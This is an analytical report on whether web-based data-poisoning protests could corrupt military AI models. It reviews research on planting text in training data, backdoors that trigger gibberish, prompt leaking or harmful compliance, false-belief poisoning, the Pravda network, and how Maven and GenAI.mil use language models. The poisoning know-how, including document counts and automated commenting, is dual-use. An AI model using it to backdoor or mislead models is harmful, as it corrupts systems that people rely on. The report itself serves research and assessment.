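After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added a cryptographic hash for each picture, a fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular downloading program. But pictures often change for harmless reasons, such as resizing. In one older dataset, only 1.1 million of the 3.3 million pictures still matched their hashes, so a developer who insists on the check loses two-thirds of the data. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional, and three datasets released after the paper first appeared had none. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random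 order or holding back each snapshot until editors had corrected it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the vulnerability.

The paper's peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that they were missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and they were right that a known defence doesn't protect people who don't use it. Neither weakness would help a mass protest much, though. One person with a little money and some technical skill can buy the domains, so a thousand supporters would add almost nothing.

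Hashes don't help with a general web crawl such as Common Crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with. Pages are expected to change, and a new comment under an old article looks like ordinary use.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the open training set Dolma 3, so Graf and colleagues looked at the rest of the web, particularly the comments that strangers can leave on ordinary pages. They estimated the inclusion probability in three stages. This is the chance that a planted item ends up in the final training data after crawling, text extraction and filtering.

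1. **The page has to accept comments.** The researchers examined 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them.
2. **The comment has to survive conversion to plain text.** They replaced real comments in stored copies of the pages with test comments averaging 37.5 words, then ran the extraction program that Dolma 3 uses. It kept 71.9% of the test comments.
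3. **The page has to survive filtering.** Simple rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed a check that they were in English, and 47.1% of the remainder scored high enough for quality. Only 5.5% passed all three.

Multiplying the stages gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Material that someone tries to plant on a page picked at random from the crawl has roughly one chance in 750 of reaching the training data. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, or about one in 670.)

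The filters rarely removed a page because of the poisoned comment on it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than poisoned pages, because the filters score each page as a whole and a few extra sentences barely change the score. The researchers also had an AI model revise the planted text over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. Survival depended mostly on the rest of the page, which the attacker does not control.

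The 0.13% figure for comments is about twice the 0.067% figure for Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues make this comparison to show that the ordinary web deserves as much attention as a few famous sources, and it does support that. But the figures don't directly compare how much an attacker could poison. An attacker would have to attempt every page in the crawl to poison 0.13% of it. That figure is also a share of crawled pages before filtering, while 0.067% is a share of documents in a filtered dataset. And a page with one planted comment contains far less of the attacker's text than a rewritten article.

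The 0.13% estimate is probably too high for a real campaign. The researchers posted test comments only on private copies of website software, because posting on real sites could have harmed the people who run them. The estimate therefore doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. It is also based on pages that Common Crawl had already collected, whereas a real comment would be collected only after the crawler returned to the page.

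A comment section may also require an account. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, fewer than a quarter of pages with comments let people post them without one. That count doesn't match the size of the main sample, so it is only a rough guide, but applying it would cut the estimate to about 0.03%, less than Wikipedia's share. People can usually register for an account, though this takes longer.

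The greatest uncertainty is about commercial developers. Graf and colleagues were able to test one pipeline because its makers publish it, but the companies whose models armed forces are most likely to buy do not publish theirs. These companies may run their own crawlers, filter more strictly or discard comments altogether, so their figure could be well above or below 0.13%.

### Why advertisements fail

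Graf and colleagues also tested whether someone could pay to put text on other people's pages. This might seem easy for a campaign with some money, because advertising networks place advertisements on huge numbers of websites without asking each owner to approve the wording.

Planting text through advertisements fails because the page a website sends out contains only an empty slot, which a script fills when a visitor's browser loads the page. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts, so it captures the empty slot. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in its data.

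Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a full browser. Most advertising slots now filled, but three-quarters of them held the advertisement in a sealed frame that the surrounding page cannot read. About 6% contained readable text, but none of it came from advertisers. It was either stray code or links that Google generates when it has no advertisement to show. Websites seal off advertisements for reasons unrelated to AI, but doing so also keeps them out of training data.

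### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the closest thing to a real-world test of planting material on a mass scale, because its propaganda is apparently aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. Its effect on trained models is still disputed.

The 33% rate at which chatbots repeated the network's claims comes from NewsGuard's original report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The report accused the network of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, a phrase that fits search better than training. As evidence of intent, it quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned Moscow propagandist, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Propagandists have an interest in telling officials that their work succeeds, and Alyukov and colleagues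 note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Alyukov and colleagues, whose own test produced a rate of only 5%, also objected that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its scoring rules, relied on obscure questions, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. Of the 34 answers in their test that cited Pravda sites, 14 came from prompts borrowed from NewsGuard and the other 20 from prompts written to match very specific stories that appeared only on Pravda sites. Prompts about broad, widely debunked claims produced no such answers. Only four of the 34 answers used the Pravda links to support a false claim, though about a third treated the sites as one side of conflicting reports.

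This supports their explanation of the citations, but a model that had absorbed Pravda's claims in pretraining could repeat them without citing anything.

NewsGuard's audits in 2026 show that the results depend strongly on how the question is worded. In April it tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, on ten false claims about the Iran war from Russian, Iranian and Chinese sources. Some prompts were neutral, some were leading and treated the claim as fact, and some were openly malicious, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*. NewsGuard reports that in French, Le Chat gave false information in response to one of the ten neutral prompts, seven of the leading ones and nine of the malicious ones. An average over all three kinds is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user would see.

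The 33% also needs a baseline. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about topics in the news more than 28% of the time. The two tests used different claims and chatbot versions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but chatbots seem to repeat many falsehoods whether or not Pravda spread them. Results also vary widely between products. When NewsGuard tested Anthropic's Claude on Pravda claims in May 2025, Claude gave false information in response to 3 of 45 prompts and never cited the network's sites.

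According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Because it switched sources in this way, Copilot was almost certainly finding the claims through search.

### What training archives contain

Searching the data is a better way to settle the question. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). The archive held 37 of the site's pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all of those had been in a single monthly release, which contains about 2 billion items, they would have made up only one in 50,000. But they show that the network's pages are reaching a source that many developers start from.

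DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had learned from particular articles by giving it an article's opening sentence and seeing whether it continued word for word. The test could not work for Pravda, because most of the network's material appeared after the model's training data ends in December 2023. But the model reproduced almost verbatim an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

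The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages do not always get into a model. That is certainly true, but the test cannot show it, because models learn from a great deal of text that they cannot recite. *TildeOpen LLM* reports a test in which the model was given the first half of 965 documents from its own training data. Only 51 of its continuations closely resembled the real second half, and most of those were computer code or translations.

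The Latvian company Tilde excluded the Pravda network's domains from TildeOpen's training data and believed it was the first developer to filter out Russian state propaganda in this way. If so, other developers who used the same public datasets may have kept any Pravda pages that their general filters missed. Blocking the domains also doesn't remove claims from the network that are repeated on other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network as a source. If an editor repeats a claim from one of its pages, the claim can enter the training data as part of Wikipedia.

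The evidence is much stronger for official state media. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a family of public training sets. Those articles had already passed the filters, a stage beyond Common Crawl, where the Pravda pages were found. The count includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as propaganda outlets. Together they made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. The share was far higher in languages with less text online, reaching 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur.

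Government-controlled outlets' share of the English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent publishers blocking crawlers. When a publisher opts out, the remaining sources gain influence, which would also help a poisoner.

Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026) that 1.64% of Chinese documents in an open training set closely matched text that the Chinese state had written or coordinated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. They then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from this material. The models completed 3–10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general web. So commercial developers' filters let through political text that a government has spread on purpose.

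However, Chinese state media had advantages that no protest movement has. Professional journalists produced it over many years, mostly for human readers, and other outlets republished it. A filter for badly written or machine-generated text is unlikely to reject it.

### Volunteers and automated posting

Graf and colleagues estimate how many pages an attacker would need to try by dividing the number of documents the attacker wants in the training data by the inclusion probability. Getting in 250 documents, the number from the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, would require trying about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could do this.

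This would be a serious undertaking for volunteers. If all 46,000 followers of r/poisonai took part, each would have to try about four pages. If only one in a hundred did, which may be more realistic for an online group, each participant would have to try more than 400. Many attempts would take only seconds because most pages don't accept comments, but volunteers would also face moderators, spam filters and registration forms, which the estimate leaves out.

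The Pravda network's output was already far more than volunteers could match in 2024, and it has grown since. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counted up to 23,000 Pravda articles a day in May 2025, as Pulse Z reports. To match that, every follower of r/poisonai would have to publish an article every two days. Even so, Common Crawl had collected almost none of the pages on Pravda's English site by November 2024, though they date back to 2023. A protester's new blog, with a handful of posts and few links to it, could easily go uncollected for as long.

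Spam filters are designed to catch thousands of near-identical comments from a single program. They are less likely to catch comments from volunteers, who write differently from one another. But this advantage is shrinking because language models can now produce many variations on a message.

One determined person with a program can therefore get planted material into training data more easily than a crowd working by hand. The popularity of protest tools is a poor guide to the risk, since a campaign with 50 supporters could plant more material than one with 50,000 if one of the 50 automated the work.

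A loosely organized group also has trouble agreeing on what to plant. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiments all taught the model the same thing, but members of r/poisonai write about topics as unrelated as rabid politicians and three-bean soup. If 250 unrelated falsehoods reached a training set, each would be a separate attempt supported by only one document.

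## How much poisoned data it takes to change a model

The third premise is that planted text that reaches the training data changes the finished model. How much text this takes depends on the poisoner's aim. A few hundred documents can install a simple backdoor in a model of moderate size. Small amounts of poison can also change which claims a model presents as true, but in one recent test, post-training removed most of this change. Making a model worse in general requires poisoning a larger share of the data, and it is the only aim for which the effects of unrelated efforts add up.

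### Poisoning a fixed share of the data

Researchers used to poison language models mostly after pretraining, because training a large model from scratch is expensive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data and checked whether the effects survived post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights), on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave each model the usual post-training for a chatbot, using clean data.

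The researchers tested four attacks, each in separate models. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth, false-belief poisoning, needed no trigger and trained models to favour one product over its competitor or to get a factual comparison wrong, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. After post-training, every attack had a measurable effect except the one meant to produce compliance with harmful requests. Ordinary safety training overwrote that compliance, although the trigger still often made the model's answers incoherent.

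The gibberish backdoor was the most persistent. In some models the trigger worked on every prompt, and without the trigger the answers looked like a clean model's. Zhang and colleagues repeated this experiment with smaller shares of poisoned data. Poisoning 0.01% of the data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and the backdoor was still clearly present at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

Even 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset is a billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison that much through Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the data for the models they were imitating. If an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, as Carlini and colleagues had estimated, that would poison about 0.27% of the dataset. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, where the same calculation gives about 0.004%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable,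 since one counts tokens and the other documents. If backdoors really required a fixed share of the data, they would also become harder to install as training sets grew.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the amount of poison has to grow with the dataset. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination of model and dataset size, they tested 100, 250 and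 500 poisoned documents, training three models with each number to allow for chance.

The researchers tested the gibberish backdoor, which had proved the most durable in the work of Zhang and colleagues. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured its effect using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled. In the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training.

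The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the poison rate was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the smallest model's standard dataset, more than 20 times their share in the largest model's. The backdoor was about equally strong in both models, which suggests that the share of poisoned data did not determine its strength.

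This is good evidence that size alone does not protect a model from a simple backdoor. But the experiments stop at 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that DFRLab tested, has about 30 times as many. The required number of documents stayed flat as models grew, so it is unlikely to suddenly become enormous in larger ones, but 250 might not be enough for them.

The documents were also much longer than anything most people would post under an article. In their estimate of about 190,000 pages, Graf and colleagues treat a comment of some 40 words as equal to one of these documents, but nobody has shown that the two are equal.

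Gibberish is also about the simplest thing a backdoor can produce. Souly and colleagues say more complicated behaviour might need more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* points out that Souly's and Zhang's teams tested only what chatbots write, not the actions of AI agents.

A backdoor of this kind also does not make a model worse in everyday use. Souly and colleagues gave one backdoored model eight standard tests of language and reasoning, and its scores were all within one percentage point of the clean model's.

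### Why the count matters more than the percentage

Each poisoned document pushes the model's weights towards linking the trigger with gibberish. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding billions of them reduces the poison's share of the data but adds little that contradicts it. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

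The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch languages after a trigger. The backdoor worked 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The poisoned share therefore ranged from 9% down to 0.05%.

A poisoning percentage means little without the size of the dataset. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) found that poisoning 1% of the data made a small model much more toxic towards users writing in African American Vernacular English. Their dataset had about 4,000 clean examples, so 1% was only around 40, whereas 1% of a pretraining set would be a vast amount of text. They also poisoned fine-tuning data, which people cannot reach by posting on the web.

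The number of poisoned documents needed might not stay constant when ordinary documents contradict them. Ordinary documents don't mention an invented trigger, but many give the height of Everest. Someone who wants a model to claim that Mont Blanc is taller has to counteract all of those, and a larger dataset will usually contain more of them.

### How much of a backdoor later training removes

Souly and colleagues also studied a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point with poisoned examples mixed in. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

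The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean data alone. It faded at different speeds in the three versions the researchers compared, and they didn't think three cases were enough to explain why. In a commercial model, planted documents would probably be scattered throughout pretraining, so only some of the clean data would come after the last one.

Post-training had a much larger effect. The researchers simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer in English even when a user wrote in German. This brought the backdoor's success rate in Pythia close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 of these examples were enough to bring the rate below 30%, though the backdoor never disappeared completely.

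None of this required knowing the trigger, which is encouraging for developers. But the researchers did know what the backdoor made the model do, and they chose examples that taught the opposite. Teaching models to refuse harmful requests is likewise a main purpose of real safety training, but developers have no particular reason to include examples that teach against gibberish. This may be why, in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the gibberish backdoor survived post-training and the one for harmful requests did not. They suggest instead that their models, which had completed only about 5% of a full pretraining run, may not have been capable enough to learn the more complicated behaviour.

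By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors could persist through safety training, especially in larger models. However, they inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning the models directly, which gives an attacker far more control than planting web pages does. Souly and colleagues call the findings on persistence inconclusive and acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from poisoned pretraining data to a backdoor that still works after realistic post-training. The claim that 250 web documents could compromise a finished commercial model is therefore an extrapolation from their results.

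### False beliefs before and after post-training

For a protester, one advantage of false-belief poisoning over a backdoor is that nobody has to get a trigger into the finished system. Graf and colleagues tested it on three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the poisoned text, then post-trained them on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour.

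A model's score was how often it rated the statement favouring the poisoner's company as more likely. Before post-training, a clean model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference. The table shows how much poisoning changed the score of a model that size, compared with a clean model at the same stage of training.

| Poison rate | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
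|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |
| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |

A shift of 19 points is large, but most of it disappeared during post-training unrelated to cars, aircraft or vaccines. The remaining shift is hard to distinguish from chance because the test used only 20 held-out comparisons per pair of companies. In the 709-million-parameter models, the highest poison rate even left a smaller shift than either lower rate.

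Post-training removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continued, post-training would remove almost all of the shift from a commercial model, but the largest model tested here is far smaller than commercial models. Zhang and colleagues found that false beliefs persisted after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different post-training data, and neither result shows what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

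A small percentage of poison can still be a large amount of text. The 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1% means about 52 million tokens of poison, over 100 times as much as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. The lowest rate means about 520,000 tokens, close to the total in those documents. Graf and colleagues measured which statement a model assigned a higher probability, not the answers it would give users. A model can assign slightly higher probabilities to statements that favour Citroën and still give a balanced answer when asked which car to buy.

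Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular public training set, with medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*). Models trained on the result were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on the standard tests for medical AI, so a hospital that relied on those tests would not have noticed the difference.

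The Pile contains a great deal of accurate medical writing, so the study shows that accurate text does not always protect a model from poison that contradicts it. This may be partly because the researchers concentrated the poison. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the study, describes the attacks as aimed at particular medical topics. The study's supplementary counts show that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common in The Pile, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest. Poison that makes up 0.001% of a dataset can therefore be a much larger share of its text about one obscure drug, just as a hundred Nightshade pictures can outweigh the clean pictures of a single concept.

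The study covered in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* is evidence that a determined group could mislead a model on a subject it chose. The misinformation was about selected medical topics, and the study does not show that it made the models less accurate on other subjects. Futurism therefore overstated the result when it reported that poisoning 0.001% of the data makes "the entire training set" likely to spread errors. The researchers also edited the dataset themselves, so the misinformation did not have to get past a crawler or a filter.

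### Making a model worse in general

General degradation follows a different rule from backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that were identical except that one model's data contained poison, and compared how well they predicted clean text. They defined the damage, Δ, as the relative increase in perplexity, and found that it approximately followed

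Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If ε falls towards zero, so does the damage. A fixed amount of poison therefore does less harm in a larger dataset, other things being equal, which was not true of the gibberish backdoor.

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as the poison is diluted. Simple theory predicts that a is 2. A fully trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where small changes to its weights raise the loss very little. The poison shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of that shift, so cutting the poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth.

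In the experiments, the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues think this is because much of what a model can learn comes from rare and extreme examples. A training process that ignores unusual data resists poison but loses some of these examples. They derived the exponent exactly for a much simpler statistical model. It is q/(q + 2) when data is limited relative to the size of the model, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful, where a higher q means fewer extreme examples. With q = 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poison to a tenth would divide the damage by about 5 in the first case and about 32 in the second.

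Small amounts of poison may do more harm than simple theory predicts, but diluting them still helps. Halder and colleagues had to use larger poison rates than the backdoor studies because they were looking for an overall decline in quality. Their results can't be used to forecast the effect on a commercial model, since the fitted numbers kept changing with scale and training time. The results also concern language prediction in general, and faulty code like Poison Fountain's might affect programming ability differently.

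### What a group can do that individuals cannot

In each of these experiments, one team controlled all the poisoned data. A protest would have many contributors who had never met, and whether their contributions reinforce each other depends on whether they train the model to do the same thing. Research on "algorithmic collective action", in which people change their own data to steer a company's algorithm, gives a way to analyse this.

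Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, considered a company that trains a classifier on its users' data. A group of users wants the classifier to give a particular answer whenever it sees a certain signal, such as an unusual feature in a document. If the classifier is as accurate as its data allows, the group's success rate S is at least

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) ÷ α) × ξ × Δ.

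Here α is the share of the data that comes from the group, and ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. Δ now measures how strongly that other data favours a different answer when the signal is present, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Hardt and colleagues also derived a version for imperfect classifiers and corrected part of it in 2024, but the correction does not affect this simpler case.

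Suppose a group supplies 1% of the data and Δ is 1. If the signal appears in 0.1% of the remaining data, the formula guarantees a success rate of about 90%. If it appears in 1%, the guaranteed rate falls to 1%, though the group might do better because the formula gives only a minimum.

The fraction (1 − α) ÷ α is the number of ordinary items for each of the group's items. Multiplying it by ξ gives the number of ordinary items containing the signal for each one that the group planted. Data without the signal does not affect the comparison. This agrees with the finding that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, since almost no clean document contains the trigger.

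Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a website for freelancers, in more than 2,000 training runs of a classifier that listed each person's skills. When the group could change both the text and the skill labels in the training data, it controlled the classifier's answers by changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés with the skill in question, or between 1% and 5% of the dataset. Even then, it could not reliably control which skill the classifier ranked first.

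The web is a much less favourable setting for protesters than a freelance site is for its users. The site already has its users' résumés, while a protester's page may never reach a training set. Freelancers can also repeat the signal in their résumés when they next apply for work, but protesters have no such access to a military system. A classifier picks from a short list of answers, and it does not go through the post-training that removed most of the false beliefs in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. Half a percent of one website's users is a few hundred people, whereas half a percent of a trillion-token dataset is 5 billion tokens.

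The theory also assumes that every member carries out the same plan. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with some members getting their instructions slightly wrong. In the worst cases the success rate fell from nearly 100% to just under 60%. One group that made up 0.5% of the data, with 40% of its members making mistakes, did worse than a group half its size with 10% making mistakes.

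### Whether unrelated falsehoods accumulate

Karan and colleagues extended the formula to include a second group. The second group's data reduces the first group's guaranteed success only to the extent that it pairs the same signal with a different answer. Data unrelated to the signal has no effect.

Most posts on r/poisonai are unrelated in this way, so each story appears in only one document. In the backdoor experiments, even 100 documents that all taught the same thing were not enough. Those experiments tested a different kind of poisoning, so the number doesn't transfer directly, but it gives little reason to expect a single document to have much effect.

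Groups that work on the same subject can hinder each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes experiments in which a group that succeeded almost every time on its own had its success rate drop to nearly 25% when another group acted on the same system. The interaction can also help a group by accident. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, note that real campaigns are usually decentralised and split into several groups, while most of the theory assumes only one. The theory therefore probably overestimates how well such protests work.

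Some falsehoods accumulate without anyone planning it, because people repeat the ones they like, as they did with the rabies story. Llama 3.1 could recite the Russian state media article, which suggests that repetition can leave a lasting trace in a model. But the corrections that a popular hoax attracts can also enter the training data, so in the formula Δ rises along with α.

Self-interest won't bring contributors together either. Hardt and colleagues also asked when joining a group is worth the trouble. If joining costs c, and people who stay out still enjoy a fraction γ of the benefit, it pays to join only when

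S > c ÷ (1 − γ).

For freelancers, γ may be well below 1, since someone who leaves the signal out of a résumé misses much of the benefit. If protesters managed to damage a military model, everyone who wanted that result would benefit, including those who had done nothing, so γ would be close to 1 and the threshold out of reach. People also join protests out of anger, solidarity or amusement, whether or not the poison works, so their participation is not evidence that it does.

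General degradation is the exception, because the contributors don't have to agree on anything. If only the total share of bad text matters, soup, rabies and buggy code can all add to it. But for the 46,000 followers of r/poisonai to supply 0.1% of a trillion-token dataset, each would need to get about 22,000 tokens, or very roughly 16,000 words, past all the filtering. Leading developers train on many trillions of tokens, and the web text they collect already contains plenty of nonsense that nobody wrote as a protest.

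## Which military AI systems learn from the public web

The fourth premise, that poisoning harms the military customer in particular, depends first on which military systems learn from the web. Someone posting on Reddit cannot poison a model trained only on radar recordings. Military AI falls roughly into four kinds.

| Kind of system | What it takes from the web | What a wrong output could affect | Who or what could stop it |
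|---|---|---|---|
| General assistants built on commercial models | Much of the text in pretraining | Paperwork, supply orders and plans | The person who asked |
| Decision-support systems that include a language model | The language model's pretraining text, but little else | Intelligence summaries and the choice of targets | Analysts, and the officer who approves a strike |
| Perception models trained on sensor data | Usually little or nothing | Whether an object counts as a vehicle, a weapon or a person | Confidence scores, and analysts who check the labels |
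| Tools that search open sources | Live web pages, plus the language model's pretraining text | Background research and intelligence assessments | Analysts who compare sources |

Most of the public information concerns the United States, which uses all four.

### Assistants for office work

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, gives Pentagon staff versions of the chatbots that the public uses. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of the model from Elon Musk's AI company. The Pentagon has about 3 million staff. The portal had almost 1.7 million users in July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September it had had more than 2 million in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

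The number of users is a poor measure of how much the military relies on the portal. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, counted "tens of millions of prompts" from 1.6 million people in the first six months, an average of roughly 6 to 60 prompts per person.

Most of the work is routine. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with the uses at OpenAI, who described document-heavy tasks in personnel, logistics and contracting. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) gives travel forms as another example. OpenAI and Pentagon officials said they did not want to use the portal's models for combat (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, Nextgov, 2026). OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much computing power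 and connectivity for combat use. But the Pentagon has also insisted on the right to use AI products as it likes, so this preference could change.

Most wrong answers from such an assistant would waste time or money. Some could do more harm. The Department of War also recommends ChatGPT Mil for planning and logistics, and a bad supply plan could leave a unit without parts. The person who asked for the plan would normally read it before using it. That check is weaker for agents, AI programs that carry out several steps on their own, because people are unlikely to read every step. The department says its staff have already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents.

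### The language model inside Maven

The best-documented decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, built by the data analytics company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, the programme that Google left in 2018. Maven combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite pictures and other data on one map. The version used by US forces in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

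Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). They also say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Its uses are spreading beyond targeting to logistics, force readiness and budgets (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands.

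Maven uses several kinds of software. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, computer-vision models label possible targets in drone or satellite pictures. A user selects one, and Maven compares available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the attack.

The language model, added later, lets analysts ask questions in ordinary English, looks for patterns in thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has filled this role. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders using the combined system to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

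Forecast International, in *AI in Iran* (2026), treats Maven as the more important system for finding targets in the Iran war, with Claude as one part of it. It rejects the assumption, common in commentary on the war, that Claude was the main means of finding targets. If that is right, it limits what a false belief from the web could do. Such a belief could slant a summary or the reasons for ranking one site above another, but it wouldn't make a missile launcher appear in a satellite picture. Even then, the model often works from reports that the military supplies, so its pretraining has less influence on the answer than it would if the model were asked an open question.

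The language model inside Maven may also change. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic, which makes Claude, a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute, and DefenseScoop later reported that the department was poised to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. CSIS found it unclear which companies' models, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

### Models that read sensor data

Perception models turn pictures, radar returns and other sensor readings into labels. Armed forces want these models because their sensors collect far more data than people can look at. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's imagery.

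According to CSIS, language models learn from web text, books and code, while developers often train vision models on specialised data for one task. A model learns little from ordinary photographs about what a rocket launcher looks like from orbit, and protesters can't add pictures to the military's own drone footage. Vision models are therefore usually the hardest of the four kinds for protesters to poison.

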